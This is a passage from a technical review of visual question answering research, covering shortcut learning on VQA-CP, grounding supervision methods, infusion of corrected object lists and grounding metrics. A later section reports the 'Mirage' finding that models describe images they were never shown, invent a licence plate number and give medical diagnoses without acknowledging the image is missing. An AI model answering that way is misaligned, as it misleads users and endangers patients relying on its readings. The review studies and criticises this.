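To check whether the small differences could be due to noise, the researchers divided the test questions into 5,000 subsets, averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs, and compared the versions with Welch's t-test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. The probability was between 0.3 and 1.0 for versions of the same method, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.0 to one decimal place for any version compared with UpDn. A high probability doesn't prove that two versions are equally good, but the differences here are too small to need much explanation.

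Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right, so the researchers also counted the questions on which two versions were both right or both wrong. HINT with human regions agreed with its three control versions on 90 to 92% of questions, and SCR on 89 to 92%. Agreement with UpDn was lower, at 84% for HINT and 86% for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the versions don't work in fundamentally different ways. But the two random versions of HINT agreed with each other on 97% of questions, so the human regions seem to have changed some predictions, though they didn't increase the number of correct ones.

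### How a model can gain by forgetting

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the gains came from the extra training making the models forget part of the answer prior, which raises accuracy when the test reverses the prior and lowers it otherwise. The training accuracy in the table also suggests this. UpDn answered 84.0% of its training questions correctly, and all the versions of HINT and SCR scored 8 to 14 points lower. A model that had learned to use the image should do well on both the training and test questions.

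Accuracy also fell on new questions from VQA v2, where the answer frequencies stay the same, which suggests that the fall in training accuracy was not just a harmless reduction in memorisation. HINT and SCR with human regions both scored 61.3% there, three points below UpDn. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on VQA v2, from 62.9% to 63.4%. The results differ because they had continued to train on all the VQA v2 questions, including those without attention maps, whereas for VQA-CP the published methods used only questions with human evidence. When Shrestha and colleagues used only such questions for both datasets, accuracy on VQA v2 declined throughout the extra training.

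If forgetting is enough, a method with no evidence at all should work just as well. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0).

P is the list of the model's scores, A is the list of correct scores, and 0 is a list of zeros. BCE (binary cross-entropy) treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction and penalises a score more the further it is from its target. The paper gives λ as 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix. Applying this method to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test to 48.9%. Accuracy reached 48.5% with a different random 1% on each pass and 48.2% with all the questions. Training accuracy fell to between 75.7% and 78.0%, a smaller drop than with most versions of HINT and SCR.

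The formula alone doesn't explain why "yes" should overtake "no". If a model can't tell certain questions apart and an answer is correct for a share q of them, the score that minimises the loss is q / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, scores of 0.8 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes" would become 0.4 and 0.1, so the model would still answer "no". The gain probably comes from the short extra training run, which disturbs what the model had learned without reaching that minimum. This is consistent with forgetting, but the experiment doesn't show in detail how it happens.

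A breakdown by type of answer supports the idea more directly.

| Model | Regions used in training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | none | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT | human | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| | irrelevant | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| | random, fixed | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR | human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| | irrelevant | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| | random, fixed | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
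| Scores pushed to zero, 1% of questions | none | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model scores higher if it just answers "no" less often. This is similar to the banana example, where the model lost its prior and guessed. On counting questions, which require finding the objects, the methods gained at most two points.

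Correct regions may have helped slightly on questions with other answers (last column), where guessing is hard. On these questions, SCR scored 1.6 points higher with human regions than with irrelevant ones, and 2.9 points higher than with random ones. It scored lower with human regions than with either alternative on yes/no questions, which cancels the gain in the overall score. Even on questions with other answers, SCR with human regions beat UpDn by only 0.8 points and the method without evidence by 0.2.

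### Whether the models used the right regions

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer rested on the wrong part of the image. They counted an answer as improperly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was not among the three regions that the human evidence ranks highest. The measure is

CPIG = (correct answers with improper grounding / all correct answers) × 100%,

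where CPIG stands for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded". It was 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR, both with human regions. Fewer than a third of HINT's correct answers, and about a fifth of SCR's, depended most on a region that people considered important.

These figures were still lower than those for the control versions, so training on human regions improved grounding a little. For HINT, the correlation between the model's and humans' rankings of regions rose from 0.01 to 0.10 on VQA-CP, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the versions with random regions. The SCR results make less sense, because the version with irrelevant regions had a higher correlation (0.06) than the one with human regions (0.03).

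In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the control with irrelevant regions and got almost the same result. HINT scored 47.5% on VQA-CP with human regions and 47.2% with inverted ones. A later method they tested, CSS-V, scored 57.9% with human regions and 58.1% with inverted ones.

Han and colleagues measured grounding as the share of right answers with correct grounding minus the share of wrong answers with correct grounding. They subtracted the second share because a model that finds the right region equally often whether its answer is right or wrong is probably not using the region to answer. The difference was 3.9 points for UpDn, 10.3 for HINT with human regions and 2.9 for HINT with inverted regions. The human labels had thus tied attention to the right region more closely to giving the right answer, but overall accuracy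 was the same with human and inverted regions. Both measures are needed to see that grounding changed and that this change did not cause the eight-point gain in accuracy.

These experiments refute the original explanation of the gains, that HINT and SCR improved results on VQA-CP because they used human-marked evidence. They don't show that grounding supervision can't work, since they cover only one model design from 2018 and human-marked evidence for less than a tenth of the questions. A later reply argues that the evidence labels were too faulty for a fair test. Shrestha and colleagues still thought visual grounding was worth pursuing. They recommended reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy and building artificial datasets in which every question comes with its correct image region.

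VQA-CP also made it hard to detect a benefit from correct labels. Any method that reduced the prior could gain more than 20 points on yes/no questions, so the total score would hide an effect of one or two points on the remaining questions.

### Methods fitted to a known reversal

The answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test are roughly the inverse of those in training, and users of the dataset knew this. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* argues that most methods exploited it, by design or by accident. The random guessing described earlier, which favours answers that were rare in training, also got 49% of the number questions right, four times as many as a trained UpDn model, but almost none of the questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

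An even simpler trick is to take a trained model and always discard its highest-scoring answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%, but overall accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.9% on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data.

Two common practices hid such losses. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test-set score, which in effect tuned their methods to the reversal. They then checked ordinary accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and a method that inverts frequencies does less damage. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* demonstrates this with a model trained to give the correct answer a low score whenever the question comes with a random image. With the best setting on the test set, it scored 55.4%, more than any of the published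 methods in the comparison. The copy trained on VQA v2 lost only 2.7 points compared with UpDn, but the loss was 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP questions with the training frequencies. The paper proposes setting aside 8,000 training questions for this check, using the same model throughout, and judging methods mainly by questions whose answers aren't numbers or yes/no.

The same paper mentions a possible leak that especially affects HINT and SCR. The questions with human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so further training on them could reveal the test frequencies to the model, whichever regions it learns. This might be one reason the wrong regions worked, but it is unlikely to be the main one, because training attention on the same maps brought no improvement, and pushing scores to zero worked on random samples of the whole training set.

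Han and colleagues found odder evidence that a high score doesn't have to reflect an ability to answer questions. They took LMH, a method that reduces reliance on the question by modelling the prior separately during training, and gave its answering part the image but not the question. This model scored 27.2% on VQA v2 and 43.7% on VQA-CP, where it beat UpDn with both the image and the question.

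Later benchmarks keep the training data unchanged and measure accuracy on rare answers in the test set. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) grouped questions by topic and measured accuracy on the uncommon answers in each group, such as a blue rose. UpDn got 42.1% of these right. Three methods for reducing bias, none of which used image regions marked by people, got between 30.8% and 35.7%. The one that scored highest on VQA-CP, at 52.0%, got only 32.2% of the rare answers right. All three were also less accurate than UpDn on common answers, so they had weakened the prior without learning to use the image any better.

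Models can also use shortcuts other than the answer prior for a question type. A model might answer "green" because the question mentions grass, or "tennis" because it has detected a racket, without checking what the question is about. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces nine shifted tests, each for a different combination of question type, keywords and visible objects. LMH, which does well on VQA-CP, outperformed UpDn on only a few of them.

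Researchers continued to compete on VQA-CP. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a record accuracy of 71.3%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, treats a fall in accuracy on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning. That is reasonable for an ordinary model such as UpDn, which has no special reason to do badly except its reliance on the prior. But a method that restores the lost accuracy hasn't necessarily removed the shortcut.

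### Answer priors in current models

VQA-CP works only if researchers control the training data, which is rarely possible with current multimodal models. Newer tests instead use images that contradict common expectations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) tests nine models this way, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, and separately estimates how much the language prior contributes to each answer.

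Linguistic priors still affect vision-language models, even if the models no longer always give the most common answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined how models complete sentences about images. Across 2,839 examples, both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B were less likely to produce a correct completion when the linguistic prior was strong. The paper concludes that such priors can override the benefit of visual evidence.

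*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that in many of these failures the model has registered the relevant evidence and could use it, but answers from a stronger learned expectation. Similarly, Selvaraju and colleagues found in 2019 that directing attention to the right region left the answers unchanged. In the 2026 paper, showing the model a few solved examples of the same task, with their images, reliably reduced the problem where the image contradicted the learned expectation. This required no evidence labels or further training, but it didn't reliably help with tasks the model was already bad at.

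## Image questions with verified objects

The HINT and SCR trials relied on an object detector to describe each image, and detectors often miss the relevant object or mistake it for something else. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that this made such trials unfair, because training a model to rely on an object can't help if the object is missing from its input. Correcting the inputs alone raised accuracy on part of a shifted test by 6.6 points, and adding grounding supervision raised it by up to 6.3 more.

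### What the evidence labels pointed to

The main experiments use GQA, a 2019 dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in it and their names, attributes, positions and relations. Software generated the questions from templates and these scene graphs, so for most questions the dataset also records which objects matter.

The usual features for an image region are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Reich and Schultz replaced them with symbolic features, which describe the objects predicted by the detector. Each image has up to 100 entries, each with an object's coordinates and its name and attributes, encoded as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). A program can compare these entries with the scene graph. All the relevant objects were present and correctly named and described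 for only 30% of the training questions and 26 to 27% of the questions in the test sets.

The evidence labels had a further fault. Earlier methods scored each detected object by its position alone:

s = max<sub>r</sub> IoU(detected box, true box r),

where r runs through the objects that matter for the question. One of the paper's examples asks what animal is in the picture, and the answer is "cow". Suppose the detector has called the cow a rock and has also found a patch of grass whose box mostly overlaps the cow's. Both entries get high scores, so training pushes the model to answer "cow" on the strength of a rock and some grass.

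Matching by content is stricter because it requires an object's name and attributes to be correct, as well as an IoU above 0.5 between its box and the true one. With the same overlap threshold, matching by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, and matching by content marked 2.6. More than half of the objects that the usual labels would have trained a model to rely on were therefore irrelevant.

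Earlier work had also linked poor inputs to poor grounding. *SwapMix* (2022) gave models "perfect sight" during training on GQA and found that their reliance on irrelevant objects depended heavily on the quality of the visual input.

### Infusion and the verified test questions

Reich and Schultz call their correction "infusion". For each training question, they compare the detected objects with the relevant objects in the scene graph. If the detector found a relevant object but got its name or an attribute wrong, they replace the error. If it missed the object, they add an entry for it. The cow in the example would get its correct name, but mistakes about irrelevant objects would stay.

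Reich and Schultz correct only the training inputs. At test time, every model receives the detector's own output, as it would in use. They also report accuracy on a verified subset, the test questions for which the detector got all the relevant objects right, to find out what the models can do when the evidence is available. Their shifted test, like VQA-CP, changes the answer frequencies. It contains about 161,000 questions, of which 42,000 are verified.

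### VisFIS and attention alignment

The most successful method in these tests was VisFIS, from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, who also created the shifted version of GQA. HINT and SCR train only the sensitivity of the answer to each region. VisFIS also runs the model with some of the objects hidden. Its loss is

L = λ<sub>1</sub>L<sub>answer</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>L<sub>suff</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>L<sub>unc</sub> + λ<sub>4</sub>L<sub>align</sub> + λ<sub>5</sub>L<sub>inv</sub>,

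where L<sub>answer</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong answers and the λs set the balance.

Suppose the question is what colour the car is, and the detector has found a car, a tree and a road. L<sub>suff</sub> penalises wrong answers when the model receives only the car, and L<sub>unc</sub> penalises confident answers when it receives only the tree and the road. L<sub>align</sub> penalises differences between the evidence labels and the answer's sensitivity to each object, and L<sub>inv</sub> penalises any sensitivity to the tree or the road. Hiding objects makes VisFIS stricter than HINT, since a model that always answers "red" would do badly on L<sub>unc</sub> however well its sensitivities matched the labels.

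Attention alignment is much simpler. It trains the model's attention to match the evidence labels, using cosine similarity:

cos(h, m) = Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>² · √Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub>²),

where h<sub>i</sub> is the label for object i and m<sub>i</sub> is the model's attention to it. If the labels for the car, tree and road are 1, 0 and 0 and the attention weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.32. Moving the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 raises it to 0.98. This is the kind of training that had no effect on VQA-CP when Selvaraju and colleagues tried it.

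Ying and colleagues replaced the evidence labels with random ones, the same control that HINT and SCR had failed. The table shows UpDn's accuracy on three shifted tests. CLEVR-XAI contains artificial scenes with exact evidence labels, and VQA-HAT contains the questions that have human attention maps.

| Shifted test | No evidence labels | VisFIS | VisFIS with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
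| GQA | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random labels lowered accuracy on all three tests, so correct labels did contribute to these gains. VisFIS also raised accuracy on the ordinary versions of the tests, which would not have happened if the model had only stopped relying on its answer prior. On CLEVR-XAI, however, about a third of the improvement from VisFIS didn't require labels, since training the model to answer from random subsets of the objects raised accuracy from 36.8% to 39.1%.

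These results also complicate the argument about faulty inputs, because the design of the training evidently matters as well as the quality of the inputs. Ying and colleagues used ordinary detector features and matched labels by position, which introduces errors, but VisFIS still helped. On the same GQA test, their versions of HINT and SCR scored within 0.2 points of the model without labels.

### Better inputs and better supervision

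The next table gives Reich and Schultz's results with UpDn on the verified questions of the shifted test. The two middle columns use labels matched by position, and the last column uses labels matched by content. Without supervision there are no labels to match, so the model with corrected inputs has a single score.

| Supervision | Detected objects | Corrected objects, position labels | Corrected objects, content labels |
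|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92% | 62.54% | 62.54% |
| Attention alignment | 55.25% | 63.99% | 66.17% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 63.43% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 56.13% | 63.92% | 64.34% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 66.40% | 68.84% |

With the detector's own output, VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while the other methods made little difference or lowered it. With corrected inputs and content labels, VisFIS raised accuracy by 6.3 points and attention alignment raised it by 3.6. Of the 6.3 points, 3.9 came from the position of the boxes and 2.4 from checking the content of the labels. Attention alignment may have looked useless in 2019 partly because its targets were wrong.

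About half of the 12.9-point difference between the first and last scores in the table, 55.92% and 68.84%, comes from infusion alone, so the full difference exaggerates what supervision can do. Infusion uses the evidence annotations to decide which objects to correct, but it doesn't show the model which objects matter.

The improvement doesn't look like the forgetting that Shrestha and colleagues found. On verified questions with the ordinary answer frequencies, VisFIS raised the accuracy of the model with corrected inputs from 78.8% to 81.4%. On all the ordinary questions, verified or not, infusion and VisFIS together scored 61.3%, compared with 62.1% for the plain model. This small loss must come from questions where the detector had made mistakes. On all the shifted questions, VisFIS added 3.3 points with corrected inputs and 0.9 without.

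Another comparison suggests that the benefit of supervision depends on the setting. Reich and Schultz trained UpDn on complete object lists taken from the scene graphs. It scored 63.8% on the verified shifted questions, but adding VisFIS lowered this to 63.2%. If missing evidence were the only obstacle, supervision should have worked at least as well with complete lists. Supervision may be most useful for teaching a model to pick reliable objects out of a noisy list, which the model also has to do at test time.

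Reich and Schultz also trained a reduced-size version of LXMERT, a more powerful transformer model. On the verified shifted questions, VisFIS lowered its accuracy from 64.2% to 60.9% with detected objects. With corrected objects, whether VisFIS helped depended on the quality of the labels. It lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 68.5% when the labels matched by position, but raised it to 72.7% when they matched by content. HINT lowered LXMERT's accuracy in every version, and SCR hardly changed it.

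Reich and Schultz did not include a version with corrected objects and random labels, so the evidence that correct labels matter comes from the difference between position and content, and from the control in the original VisFIS experiments. They also give no range over repeated runs for the GQA results. In a later paper, five runs of UpDn on a similar split stayed within 0.7 points of their average, so differences of less than a point mean little.

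### Measuring dependence on the right objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, devised an intervention test called FPVG, after the title, to check whether a model uses the right objects. They ask the model each question three times, with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. Grounding is good if

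A<sub>all</sub> = A<sub>rel</sub> and A<sub>all</sub> ≠ A<sub>irrel</sub>,

where A is the model's answer in each case. A model that answers "red" when it receives the whole scene or only the car, but "green" when it receives only the tree and the road, has good grounding. One that answers "red" all three times has bad grounding, because it didn't need the car.

The third run is necessary because a model that ignores the image would pass the first half of the test every time. On GQA, UpDn answered 58.0% of questions correctly with all the objects and 44.3% with only the irrelevant ones. Its grounding was good on 25.4% of questions, compared with 26.0% for a version trained with HINT and 32.6% for one trained with VisFIS. OSCAR+, a larger model pretrained on images and text, was much more accurate than any of these, at 70.5%, but its grounding was good on only 26.4% of questions.

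Reich and colleagues checked the measure by removing objects from UpDn's input one at a time to see which ones its answer depended on. The resulting rankings agreed with the relevance annotations 29.8% of the time for questions with good grounding and 16.0% for the others. Agreement should be higher for questions with good grounding, and it was, but it was low in both groups.

FPVG can also misclassify a well-grounded model. If the question is about the colour of a football player's shirt and the annotation marks only that player, the teammates remain in the irrelevant set, and a model can still get the colour from their shirts. On yes/no questions, a model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether a blue car is red may also answer "no" when the car is missing, and the test would count this as bad grounding.

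The infusion experiments also used FPVG. On the verified shifted questions, with relevant objects identified by content, UpDn had good grounding on 12.9% of questions when given detected objects and 17.4% when given corrected ones. VisFIS raised these figures to 14.5% and 22.3%. Supervision improved both grounding and accuracy more with corrected objects, although the models still lacked good grounding on most questions.

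### Grounding and reasoning

A model can find the right object and still answer wrongly. Asked which of two cars is larger, it may use both cars and compare them badly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, turn this into a logical condition for tests without shortcuts:

right answer → good reasoning and good grounding.

The arrow means that a right answer requires both. Neither is enough alone, so better grounding does not necessarily raise accuracy. If a shifted test ruled out shortcuts, every correctly answered question would have good grounding, so accuracy could not exceed the share of questions with good grounding.

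The shifted GQA test is far from this ideal. The table divides UpDn's results into the four possible combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounding | 14.94% | 8.52% |
| Bad grounding | 29.66% | 46.87% |

UpDn's accuracy was 44.60%, but it was both right and well grounded on only 14.94% of questions, so two thirds of its right answers lacked good grounding. On three other shifted tests, including a version of VQA-CP, between 28% and 36% of all questions were answered correctly without good grounding.

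These figures probably overstate the use of shortcuts because of the problem with yes/no questions. The paper's appendix gives separate results for GQA questions that ask for a name or an attribute. On the shifted test, UpDn answered 34.9% of these questions correctly, and was both correct and well grounded on 16.2%. Nearly half of its right answers were well grounded, compared with a third for all questions. Many right answers still didn't depend on the marked objects.

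The shifted test reduces the use of shortcuts but doesn't prevent it. On the ordinary version, UpDn was right with bad grounding on 45.89% of questions and right with good grounding on 18.65%. Of the 20 points of accuracy it lost on the shifted version, 16 came from right answers with bad grounding. Reich and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 on a smaller split of GQA, where the share of right answers fell from about 57% to 44% on questions with good grounding and from 53% to 30% on the rest. But these are correlations, and questions about large, clear objects may be easier both to ground and to answer.

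Ying and colleagues rated how faithfully each explanation of UpDn's answers reflected what the model had used. When an explanation was highly faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation closely matched the human labels and about 12.5% of the time if it hardly matched them. When an explanation was unfaithful, agreement with the labels had almost no relation to accuracy. However, measures of correct reasoning did not help predict which models would do well on shifted tests. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy, and the correlation was 0.85 when these measures were added.

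### Changing the object and the answer together

Models can still use other shortcuts when only the frequency of answers changes, so Reich and Schultz built a test that changes the evidence. They selected about 16,000 GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object in the image. For a question whose answer is "cat", they kept the question wording, replaced the answer with the name of another animal, such as "dog" or "bird", and edited the relevant entries in the object list to match. Up to ten replacements per question produced about 156,000 new examples. A model that relies on the rest of the scene or on the wording of the question will tend to give the original answer.

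They then trained four models with and without infusion. The table also includes VLR, which translates the question into a short program and looks up the answer in the object list using fixed rules rather than a trained component.

| Model | Training inputs | Original questions | Changed questions | Changed questions, right and well grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | Detected | 40.09% | 16.27% | 12.57% |
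| | Corrected | 41.67% | 64.36% | 61.42% |
| LXMERT | Detected | 41.95% | 13.79% | 8.96% |
| | Corrected | 42.17% | 58.66% | 54.44% |
| MMN | Detected | 43.09% | 21.07% | 16.94% |
| | Corrected | 43.77% | 59.86% | 55.60% |
| MAC | Detected | 40.44% | 15.79% | 9.83% |
| | Corrected | 40.83% | 63.91% | 61.06% |
| VLR | None | 39.08% | 81.23% | 77.26% |

Without infusion, the trained models scored about as well as VLR on the original questions but very badly on the changed ones. Infusion raised UpDn's score from 16.27% to 64.36%, and nearly all of its right answers were then well grounded. The training questions and answer frequencies were the same with and without infusion, so the model can't have improved by learning which answers to expect.

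This is strong evidence that noisy inputs encourage shortcuts. If the object that gives the answer is often missing or misnamed in training, looking it up often fails, and guessing from the surroundings works better. Once the object is reliably present, looking it up becomes the easier solution. The 48-point gain came from better training data. None of these models received grounding supervision, which tells a model where to look, so the gain is not evidence of whether such supervision helps.

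The test also suits infusion unusually well. Infusion ensures that the object named in the answer is in the training input, and the changed questions ensure that it is in the test input too. On the original questions, where the detector's mistakes remain, infusion improved UpDn by only 1.6 points. VLR's results show the same contrast, since its rules work well when the list is right and fail when it is wrong. A score of 64% on this test therefore measures whether a model has learned to look up a name in a list, and is weak evidence that it can recognise a dog.

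### From object lists to photographs

The experiments leave out much of what makes questions about images hard. Reading a symbolic list requires no perception, and GQA's template questions refer directly to annotated objects. UpDn and the reduced LXMERT are very small by current standards. Infusion also requires a description of the true scene for every training image, which most datasets lack.

Reich and Schultz tested the approach on VQA-HAT, where people wrote the questions. The available annotations cover 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 for GQA. The benefits largely disappeared. With corrected inputs, VisFIS raised the share of verified shifted questions with good grounding from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy rose only from 28.56% to 28.62%. This is the more discouraging result for anyone hoping to use grounding supervision on ordinary questions. Reich and Schultz think the poorer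 annotations and the harder questions both contributed, and they recommend GQA for this kind of analysis.

No one seems to have directly replicated infusion on raw images, which current multimodal models process without a separate object list. These models may still fail to use evidence that is plainly visible. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed models ordinary images and versions altered to contradict expectations, for example in the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary images to 46.7% on the altered ones, where it gave the usual but wrong answer to 51.3% of the questions. Adding a close-up of the relevant region raised its score by 4.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the better of two kinds of close-up added 11.8 points, but none of the six open models gained more than half a point. The prompts deliberately reminded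 the models of the usual answer, so these errors are probably more frequent than in normal use.

Several newer benchmarks check the evidence as well as the answer. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that checks both a model's answer and the box it draws, and *VISTAQA* (2026) counts a response as fully correct only if the answer and the marked pixels are both right. On satellite and aerial images, *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 43.99% of questions correctly with supporting evidence. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) found that open models often correctly answer questions about photographs taken by visually impaired people but struggle to find the right region.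 Unlike FPVG, checks of a box or marked area test only whether grounding is plausible.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to changing the object and the answer together. The researchers made 2,959 pairs of photographs by using image-editing software to change one detail so that a different answer became correct. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B to match a slowly updated copy of itself that also received a hint about the answer. For each pair, the model was trained to match the copy's probabilities for both photographs and the change in those probabilities from one photograph to the other.

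The share of pairs on which the model got both photographs right rose from 47.6% to 65.8%. Learning from the copy on the original photographs alone raised it to 60.6%, so the edited pairs and the extra term added about five points. Before training, the model was right on 62.0% of the original photographs and 79.5% of the edited ones, so it would get both right 49% of the time if its errors on the two were independent. The same calculation after training gives 65%. Both figures are close to the actual scores, so most of the improvement reflects better answers to each photograph separately.

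The experiment also included a version trained with boxes around the evidence. This version got better at locating the evidence, but its answers still responded poorly to changes in the evidence.

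## Image and video questions answered from the text alone

If a model can answer a question about a picture without the picture, a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions for leading multimodal models. The models often answered as though the images were there, describing pictures that didn't exist, and they got many benchmark questions right. These results are partly due to faults in the benchmarks and partly to faults in the models, and training on evidence could only help with the models' faults.

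### Descriptions of absent images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams, and gave them to models with no image attached. GPT-5 checked whether each response expressed doubt or mentioned that the image was missing. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt or mentioning its absence more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number "BYR 3342" for a licence plate it had not been shown. GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, also without an image.

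The prompt's wording strongly affected how often models answered as if they could see the missing image. Adding a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised that rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models acknowledged the missing image more often in their makers' chat interfaces than through the programming interface that researchers use, but when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment, they went back to answering as if they could see the image at higher rates.

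With that line in the prompt, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. An image upload that fails without warning could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis, which is a danger to patients.

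### How much accuracy survives

The researchers also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Each model's average score over the benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. The average score over the models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

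This ratio counts lucky guesses as surviving ability. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions with the images and 50% without them has a ratio of 71%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance falls from 45 points to 25, which is 56% of the original margin. Yes/no questions distort the ratio more because guessing scores 50%. A model that scores 80% with the images and only guesses without them has a ratio of 63%, although none of its ability has survived. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consisted entirely of yes/no questions in this test.

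*Mirage* gives enough detail to apply the correction to three models on three benchmarks. The last column below uses the formula Ye and colleagues proposed. Chance is 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have up to five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio, chance removed |
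|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
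| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average ratio drops from 63% to 47%. The models keep nearly half of their above-chance performance without any image, so the finding holds, but the effect is smaller than the headline figure.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. Its results conflict with the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. These figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

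In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters to answer questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. They used 100,000 of the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

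The text-only model had an advantage because it was trained on 100,000 questions made in the same way as the test, and the radiologists were not. It must have learned regularities in the wording of the questions and options. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA contains spurious correlations. Some medical datasets label the image region that holds the answer, but such labels would not remove these correlations. The result is much weaker evidence about how a multimodal model answers when it is given the X-ray.

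### Why scores fall when models are told to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. On all three benchmarks in the table, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

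They argue that the instruction changes how the model answers. When told to guess, it relies on clues in the question that it can state, such as general knowledge or an implausible option. When the prompt implies that there is an image, it describes one that would fit the question, drawing on less obvious patterns from its training. Some of these patterns seem specific to particular benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the dataset, as one would expect if it had learned patterns in that dataset or had been trained on some of its questions.

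The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, because the prompt that mentioned the missing image and told the model to guess also asked for a written reason. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, asking a model to guess can fail to identify questions that the same model answers correctly when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing.

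Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that there are two kinds of answer without an image. In one, the model works from the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that. They measured how much the wording of a question helps with

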